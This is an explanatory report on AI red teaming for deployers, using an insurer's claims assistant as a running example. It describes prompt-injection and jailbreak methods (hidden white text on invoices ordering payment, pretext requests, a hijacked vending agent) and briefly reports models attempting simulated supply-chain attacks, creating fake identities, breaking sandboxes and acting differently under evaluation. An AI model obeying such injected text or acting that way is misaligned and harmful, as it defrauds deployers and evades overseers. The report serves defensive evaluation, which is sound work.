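# In-house and vendor red teams for AI systems

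## What is AI red teaming, and who does it?

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. The attackers, who may be people or software, are the red team. The people who build, monitor and repair the system's defences are the blue team. NIST, the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming in a glossary of attacks on machine learning (2025) as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including undesirable behaviour and openings for misuse. Because the methods are only "often" adversarial, the definition also covers testers who play ordinary customers and run into harmful answers by accident. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's testers play both attackers and ordinary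 customers.

### From war games to language models

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, a form of red teaming that relied on argument rather than break-ins.

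Computer security borrowed the name "red team" for more hands-on work. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses that needed repair. NIST's glossary entry *red team* still uses the term in this sense, for a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack does and which defences work. In a companion entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team defends against these mock attackers over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions.

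Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. OpenAI has brought in outside experts for red teaming since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a mass red-teaming exercise, and in October of that year a US executive order defined AI red teaming. NIST's glossary follows that definition.

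The meaning of "red teaming" shifted as the term moved into AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition reaches beyond security and does not require an adversarial attack. Axios (2023), in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, likewise reported that the term now covered any program that lets users try prompts to see what goes wrong. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the practice has instead narrowed, because most AI red teams probe a single model without questioning the project around it. Both complaints seem fair, since red teams now look for more kinds of harm but often examine a smaller target. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, says the practice still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a specification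 in April 2025. Its scope, which the Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists in *Artificial intelligence*, starts with definitions and terminology.

### How it differs from benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of test inputs. This makes models easy to compare, but the benchmark's writers have to know in advance which harms to look for. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, red teaming takes much more human effort but can reveal new kinds of harm and harms specific to one use. In one of their cases, the testers wanted to know whether a language model could run a scam by telephone. They got the model to accept the scam as its task, gave it notes on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working automated scammer, which a fixed list of prompts would have been unlikely to do. OpenAI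 turns some of what its red teamers discover into automated tests, so new findings may later become routine benchmark items.

AI red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes penetration testing as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. An AI red team may do this, but it may also test for problems that don't involve security features, such as a chatbot treating a suicidal user badly.

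ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties audit the companies that build the most capable models, with access to non-public information, to verify the companies' safety and security claims. An auditor might therefore check whether a company ran the red team exercise it promised, and how it handled the findings, without attacking anything.

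| Method | What the tester does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs | How models compare on harms that somebody has already defined |
| Penetration test | Tries to get past security controls | That a way in exists, and how far it leads |
| Red teaming | Attacks or misuses the system in whatever way fits the danger | That a particular failure can happen, including one nobody had listed |
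| Audit | Compares claims and practices with set requirements | Whether the organisation meets them |

In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa warn against overstating how new AI testing is. AI is software, they argue, and software engineers have tested for safety as well as security for decades. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. A timing error between operations was hard to reproduce and locate, which shows that unpredictable software failures predate language models.

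Red teaming can prove that a system has a flaw, but it cannot prove that a system has none, because an untried attack might still succeed. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, therefore cautions that after a red team exercise and the repairs that follow, a system should be called "safer" in the areas the team investigated, but not "safe" in general. For language models there is also a theoretical reason for this caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a result that for any output a model has a non-zero probability of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Testers can make that prompt harder to find, but they cannot show that it doesn't exist.

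### The model, the product and the product in use

An insurer might buy access to a language model and build a claims assistant on it. The assistant reads repair invoices, medical bills and other documents that customers email, and checks them against the policy. It can approve small payments without a clerk. The company that sells the model is the supplier, and the insurer, which uses it, is the deployer.

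A tester could attack the model alone. Ahmad and colleagues define a model as an algorithm or statistical model, trained on data, that makes predictions or decisions. The tester sends it text and reads what comes back, checking, for example, whether it will write a convincing fake invoice or explain how to make a poison. The supplier can run these tests before the insurer signs a contract.

The product is the model plus everything the insurer has built around it, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the application's designer places ahead of other input), the software that extracts text from attachments, any filters, and the connection to the payment system. Ahmad and colleagues call such a combination a system. Testers can attack a copy of it that uses invented customers and no real money.

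The product in use is the same assistant working with real claims files, whatever permissions the IT department granted it, and clerks who may or may not check what it approves. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the more than 100 products they tested into "models" and "systems" and have no separate class for products in use, but their own comparison shows why one is useful. The same language model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the summary could do far more damage.

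Testing a system earlier makes the test less realistic. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's experience, only the deployed system fully represents the protections users will meet, including the monitoring and the staff who respond to abuse. But testing the deployed system reveals problems only after users have already had access. Testing earlier versions allows earlier repairs, though the findings may no longer apply to the finished product. Teams that stop at an early stage also risk what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means treating a part, such as a component tested in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

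### Who does the testing

Five kinds of tester could attack the claims assistant or the model under it. The supplier's red team tests the model, usually before release. The insurer can run its own red team or hire a testing firm. Government bodies also test AI systems. Spring and Bawa describe a US task force that examines advanced models for risks to national security and public safety, and report that CISA has received requests for penetration tests of language models. Independent researchers look for flaws without a contract from either company and report what they find. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see a need for these outsiders because developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when a system is used in a setting its developers never considered.

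Standards bodies classify testers by their relation to the object being tested. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, first-party testing is done by whoever provides the object, second-party testing by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and third-party testing by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. The same team's classification can therefore change with the object. The insurer's red team is a second party when it attacks the model the insurer bought, but a first party when it attacks the claims assistant the insurer built and provides.

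A hired firm is classified the same way as whoever controls it, so a consultancy that tests the assistant on the insurer's behalf and under the insurer's control also counts as first-party. A government tester is not always a third party, since the vocabulary includes central procurement agencies and consumer protection regulators among its examples of second parties.

Writers on AI often number the parties differently: first-party for a company's own staff, second-party for contractors, and third-party for independent outsiders. This moves the consultancy from first party to second, though its work is the same. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation. Taken literally, that definition excludes the work of the red teams at Microsoft and OpenAI. It also fits poorly with NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, under which the testing often happens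 in collaboration with the system's developers. These numbered terms are best kept for contracts and standards that define them. Otherwise, it is safer to ask who employs the testers and who controls their work.

Everyday labels are also ambiguous. A "vendor red team" may belong to the company that sells the model, or it may be a testing firm that sells red teaming. If a manager at an insurer reports that "the vendor has red-teamed it," the insurer should find out which vendor is meant, since the two may have tested different things for different clients. "In-house" is ambiguous too. Ahmad and colleagues use "internal red team" for a team within a lab or company. At OpenAI that means the supplier's staff, but at the insurer it would mean the insurer's own staff.

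In this report, "in-house red team" means the deployer's own team unless the text names the supplier's, and each mention of a "vendor red team" specifies which kind it is. An outside tester is one that neither the supplier nor the deployer employs, such as a hired firm, a government institute or an independent researcher. The term refers only to employment. A firm that an insurer hires for a month is therefore an outside tester, but it may not be independent under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires freedom from another's control or authority.

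### The vocabulary of an attack

Before attacking, the team writes a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Ahmad and colleagues frame this as a question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the insurer, one threat model might describe a customer who can send emails with attachments, has no access to the company's network, and wants money for a repair that never took place. Another might describe an honest customer who sends a badly scanned bill, with no attacker involved.

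The dishonest customer can attack the language model in two ways. If the insurer also lets customers chat with the assistant, he could try a jailbreak, which is user input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. He might ask for a forged doctor's letter under the pretence that it is for a film script. He could also write, in white text on an invoice's white background, that a manager has already approved the claim and the assistant should pay it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. NIST uses the term more widely, for any attack that exploits combining untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, and calls the hidden-document version "indirect". Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind.

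Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack similar to the invoice attack. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to someone whose AI assistant summarises messages, and the assistant puts a malicious link in the summary. The attack works because language models receive both instructions and data as text, like the insurer's system prompt and the fraudster's white text, and often struggle to tell them apart.

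Red teams usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate depends on what the testers count as an attack. Suppose a team prepares 20 doctored invoices and sends each one 10 times, because a model may respond differently to the same input. If 10 of the 200 attempts end in a payment, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of invoices that succeeded at least once could be 5%, if all ten payments came from a single invoice, or 50%, if ten different invoices each got through once. This second measure is more relevant when a fraudster can keep resending the same invoice.

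Suppliers publish some of their results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI has described red teaming in the cards for several models, including GPT-4 and o1. According to Ahmad and colleagues, such a disclosure may include which versions were attacked and when, the categories covered, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced the company's decisions. The card is often the first evidence the insurer sees, but it concerns the model or the supplier's own products, not the claims assistant, which did not exist when the supplier wrote the card.

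## What do a model supplier's own tests cover, and how should a customer read them?

The insurer could not have run most of the tests in a system card itself. The supplier can attack a model before anyone else has access to it and before a flaw has cost a customer any money. It can also attack versions of the model that it will never sell. For the jailbreak results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI removed the filters that surround the model in production to see how well the model resists jailbreaks without them.

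An unreleased model can also serve as the attacker. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a newsletter post from May 2025, describes how Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models. Anthropic used a version of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, that had no safety training to write the jailbreaks. Commercial models often refuse when a customer asks for this kind of help.

The supplier can then retrain the model using what the attacks reveal, but a customer usually has to rely on filters, narrower permissions or a clerk who checks the output. In December 2025, OpenAI's internal tests uncovered a new class of prompt injection against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI responded by training a new model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

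### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Retraining needs many varied attacks, and human testers produce too few. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that earlier automated methods could usually produce varied attacks or successful ones, but rarely both. Their method, developed at OpenAI, first generates a wide range of attack goals and then looks for attacks that achieve them.

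OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI built a broad set of simulated tasks in which an outsider might plant an instruction. Each task has its own threat model, which specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a web page banner, the body of an email or the output of a tool. A threat model for the claims assistant might let GPT-Red write the text of an invoice and count any unauthorised payment as a success.

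GPT-Red is trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward whenever it causes a valid failure. The same process trains a varied group of defender models, which earn rewards for resisting the attack and for completing their original task. If they were rewarded only for resisting, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to open any email. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

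OpenAI says it spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its basic training data). Few customers could afford that. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3. One of those predecessors discovered a type of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. This is probably the clearest example of how a supplier can use a finding, although even a one-in-twelve success rate would still be useful to a fraudster.

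OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its attacking skills from criminals, which also means that customers can't use it to test their own products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to attack with instructions hidden in images. OpenAI leaves those attacks to human testers. The weakness with images matters to an insurer whose customers send photographs of repair bills.

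### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on another company's product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulated copy, where it could try attacks and see which tools the agent used in response. After practising on the copy, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

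The case is more realistic than a benchmark because GPT-Red had incomplete information about the agent's underlying model and surrounding software. But it covers only one machine and three goals, so it doesn't yield a failure rate for vending agents, let alone for claims assistants. GPT-Red also had a faithful copy to practise on. An outside criminal might not have one, though a dishonest employee could. OpenAI could run the test because the machine was in its own office. A supplier normally has neither a reason nor permission to attack a particular customer's product.

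### Why 84% and 0.05% do not belong on the same scale

On a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The 84% is a share of scenarios and the 0.05% is a share of injections, so the two figures don't show that the failure rate fell from 84% to almost nothing.

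The 84% is a share of scenarios and the 0.05% is a share of attempts, and the same results can give very different rates by those two measures, as with the 20 doctored invoices. The two tests also used different target models, and only GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI calculated its per-attempt rates on environments it had kept out of training, so Sol had not simply memorised the test. But Sol still faced the attacker it had trained to resist, and a fraudster with a different style might do better.

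The kind of attack also differed. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, such as the insurer's system prompt. The white text on the invoice is an indirect attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. The insurer would therefore be wrong to quote the direct rate, 0.05%, as its risk from doctored invoices.

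The comparison between GPT-Red and the human testers is fairer, since both attacked the same model in the same set of scenarios. But OpenAI does not state in its announcement how many attempts each side made or how long the humans had, and software can make far more attempts than people.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

For a single attempt, a failure rate of 0.05% is negligible. But a fraudster can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

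1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.0005, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and about a 99% chance in ten thousand. At the indirect rate of 3.77%, 18 attempts give roughly even odds.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If success rates vary between scenarios, it overstates the chance of breaking a randomly chosen one through repeated attempts. For example, if one scenario out of 2,000 always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.05%. An attacker who faces one scenario chosen at random has a 0.05% chance of success whether he makes one attempt or ten thousand. The formula also overstates the chance of success when an attacker resends an identical attack, because a model that ignored an instruction once will probably ignore it again.

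Test results for repeated attempts fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success by the formula |
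|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula reaches the measured 78.6% after only eight attempts. The remaining scenarios were evidently much harder than the average suggests.

The formula also understates the defender's risk for other reasons. An attacker can learn from each failure, which raises p on later attempts. He can practise elsewhere first, as GPT-Red did with the copy of the vending agent, so that his first attempt on the real system is more likely to work. He can choose which scenario to attack, and in the imaginary test above he would pick the one where the defence always fails. Once an invoice works, he can also pass it on to other fraudsters.

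The formula shows how fast a small rate can grow, but it isn't a forecast. Where a supplier publishes measured rates for 10 or 100 attempts, the customer should use those instead. The insurer also has some control over k, the number of attempts. If it suspends automatic payments to a policyholder after two suspicious invoices, that policyholder will not get a thousand attempts.

### Two system cards side by side

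Anthropic published its Claude Opus 5 card in July 2026, and OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card in September. Both suppliers used a Gray Swan benchmark alongside their own tests. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's main results on indirect attacks, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds Anthropic's result for browser agents.

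| | GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 card (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own test of indirect attacks | 0.21% of attempts succeeded | 0% success across 129 browser scenarios |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 20.0% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the top row aren't comparable. OpenAI's 0.21%, the remainder from its published robustness figure of 99.79%, is an average over attempts in its own environments, while Anthropic's zero comes from browser tasks that Anthropic selected. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks a browser agent encounters, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

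The Gray Swan results are not fully comparable, even though they come from the same testing company and allow the same number of attempts. As the bottom row shows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one supplier's card and 27.0% in the other's. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. A customer therefore can't safely conclude that Astra is about four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. It is safer to compare each model with Sol's score in the same card. Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's and Opus 5's was a tenth, so Opus 5 was probably the more robust of the two against this kind of attack.

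OpenAI's card also lets readers compare the company's own tests with Gray Swan's benchmark. In the GPT-Red tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark the improvement was about threefold, or about 3.5-fold after using the formula to convert the figures to single attempts. The two tests contain different attacks, which could explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type, and a model is likely to do best on attacks that resemble its training. The threefold figure seems the better guide for the insurer, because the fraudsters it faces have never seen GPT-Red.

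Neither card now describes its supplier's newest model, because in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that compares suppliers directly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. The gap is wide enough that the choice of model matters, though small differences between the leaders don't.

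### What to look for in a system card

The insurer should first check that the card covers the version it will use. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, 2026, and fifteen days later published a separate report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update with the same model names. A newer version isn't always safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's disclosure that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust how readily they refuse risky requests. Sometimes a different model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Claude Fable 5.2's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model replies instead.

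The tools and settings in the test matter at least as much. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when it operated a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Protective software around the model can change the result even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. If the insurer builds its own assistant, it needs to know whether those safeguards come with the model or only with the supplier's browser product. If they don't come with the model, 31.5% is the more relevant figure, though it was measured on a browser agent, not an assistant that reads invoices.

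The meaning of a reported success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker had and what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser with an attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and reported a success rate of 1.4% with improved safeguards. That is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded, which could in principle be anything from 1.4% to 100%.

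A card should also make clear whether the attackers could adapt. A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, but its difficulty depends on when it was written and against which model. OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed jailbreak prompts came from attackers told to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse on them. This makes progress look larger than it is. OpenAI partly corrects for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it did not use to generate training data. It also runs a separate test in which attackers adjust over several turns and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

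Cisco, which sells security products, measured how much adaptation can change the results. Its researchers tested 15 models from five suppliers with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% in conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, from 64.9% to 30.9% for Nova Micro, so a customer can't estimate the conversation rate by multiplying the single-prompt rate by a constant. Settings also affected the results here. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 43.5% of the longer attacks with its reasoning mode on and 88.3% with it off. These models are no longer current and Cisco benefits when buyers worry, but it's hard to see how a commercial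 motive would produce the Nova result.

Even in a well-documented test, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Customers can't correct for this using the published figures.

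### Who graded the tests

For the GPT-Red results, OpenAI wrote the scenarios, trained both the attacker and the model under attack, decided what counted as a success and chose which figures to publish. This is a conflict of interest, because OpenAI also sells the model and gains from a low failure rate.

A supplier can publish only true figures and still leave a misleading impression through the tests it chooses and what it emphasises. This is a more realistic worry than falsification, and there is no sign that OpenAI falsified anything. A supplier has good reason to want accurate tests, since it loses customers when its product is hijacked. OpenAI's cards also contain plenty of unwelcome results. OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the 27.0% it published for GPT-5.6 Sol is worse than the figure in its competitor's card.

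OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to tell models apart. Yet NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that in June GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on the test with connected apps but only 0.910 on the one with function calls, where the model operates other software. Astra may well have closed that gap, and the replacement tests are probably harder. But without Astra's score on the old test, a customer whose assistant relies on function calls has to trust OpenAI's claim that the test is saturated.

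Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as far better behaved than Sol but left out findings by independent evaluators that appear in the system card. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Socket has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but anyone can check its point by comparing the two documents. The insurer's buyer should therefore read the system card, including the parts by outside evaluators, and not rely on the announcement.

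An outside benchmark in a supplier's card reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the supplier still decides whether to include the result. The insurer can ask for details missing from the card: the number of attempts and scenarios behind each percentage, the rule for counting a success, a few transcripts of successful attacks, and the latest scores on any test the supplier has retired. A supplier may decline, particularly to share the transcripts, but the counts and the scoring rule would be little help to a fraudster.

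## Why can a product fail when its model passed the supplier's tests?

A system card can be accurate and complete and still not show how the insurer's claims assistant will fail. The insurer's prompt, documents and payment connection change what the model reads and what happens to its answers. If the insurer trains the model further, the model itself changes too.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, use a notation that helps to keep these changes apart. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. They write the model's response as:

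r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here G is the model, i is the instruction from the application's designer, D is the set of retrieved documents, q is the user's question, and ⊕ joins the texts into a single input. When a supplier tests the bare model, there is no D, and the supplier chooses i and q. In the claims assistant, i is the insurer's system prompt, D contains policies and invoices, and policyholders write q. If the insurer fine-tunes the model by training it further on the insurer's own examples, G changes too. Tools and other software then act on the response r, so even a good response can lead to a wrong payment.

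### Instructions that models only partly follow

The insurer's system prompt might tell the assistant to rely only on the documents in the claim file. An and colleagues tested how well models follow such an instruction. They asked each model 445 harmless questions answerable from Wikipedia, supplied five random documents, and told it to use only those documents. A model that fully followed the instruction would have answered none correctly. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly from memory and Llama-2-70B answered 21.1%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 3%.

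Insurance policies differ in their details. If most household policies cover a burst pipe but this insurer's policy excludes it, a model that answers from memory may wrongly approve the claim. The supplier can measure how often the model ignores instructions to answer only from a given document, but it can't find this particular mistake because it doesn't have the policy.

### Documents can weaken a model's refusals

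In their main experiment, An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a standard search method ranked highest. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each response as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe responses with documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe responses in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

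Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained the harmful answers. Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe response 7.9% of the time when the set was safe, so harmful documents don't fully explain the failures. An and colleagues read a sample of the cases with safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous material from memory, although it had been instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the model's refusals don't carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training.

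The experiment changed both the instruction and the documents, so part of the effect may come from the instruction. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly. It used Claude to write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, then tested five small open models on 346 of them under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

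| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave the harmful answer far more often when the documents contained it. Documents on the same topic without the answer had little effect on most models. Three automated judges rated the responses, and only Qwen's were clearly more harmful with such documents than with none, while Phi's were slightly more harmful. These results support An and colleagues' claim about safe documents for some models but not in general. Their automated judges may also have passed some documents that did contain an answer. Every model gave its safest responses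 with random documents, so the extra length of the input probably did not cause the increase in harm.

The second condition is the most worrying for the insurer. Its document store might include a fraud manual that explains how people stage car accidents, so that investigators can recognise the signs. The bare model would probably refuse to tell a customer how to stage one, but the assistant might summarise the manual for him. Only the insurer can prevent this, by keeping the manual out of customers' searches, because the supplier doesn't know that the manual exists.

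Tests on a bare model can also raise false alarms. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that makes a model comply with a harmful question when appended to it. The prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B alone mostly failed once the model also received documents. Prompts developed with documents present did better, but they became less effective in use because the added text changed which documents the search returned. An insurer that relies on a list of known jailbreaks may therefore spend money blocking attacks that don't work against its product and miss others that do.

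### Training on old claims

The insurer might fine-tune its model on several thousand settled claims to teach it the company's style and payment rules. This can make the model less safe even if none of the examples is harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after further training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on harmful examples reduced their safety more.

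Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame a few unusual training examples that conflict with the safety training, and others blame training settings that change the model too aggressively. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On that view, the model's safety is fragile but recoverable.

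*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a situation closer to the insurer's, in which a cautious model is trained to answer harmless requests that it initially refuses. The paper studies when this training also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Claims work probably involves many harmless requests that a cautious model would refuse. For example, a clerk may need a summary of an arson report or of the medical notes on an overdose. It is reasonable to train the model to answer these requests, but doing so could also weaken refusals that the insurer wants to keep.

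It isn't clear how large the loss would be for a big commercial model. The insurer can measure it by asking the model the same harmful questions before and after training.

### Filters built for other dangers

Deployers worried about unsafe answers often add a filter, usually a second model that checks inputs and outputs. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested how well general-purpose filters handle one industry's risks. Their employer, Bloomberg, ran four red-team exercises on systems that answer questions about finance. Participants from security, AI engineering and finance produced 10,400 inputs. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 of these as unsafe under a list of risks written for financial firms, which included leaks of confidential information, market manipulation and advice on what to buy.

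With their default settings, four openly available filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs. Almost all of them missed the question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a stock market fund). After Gehrmann and colleagues rewrote the filters' instructions to describe the financial risks, Google's ShieldGemma caught 35% of the unsafe inputs, up from 10%, but it also wrongly flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, up from zero.

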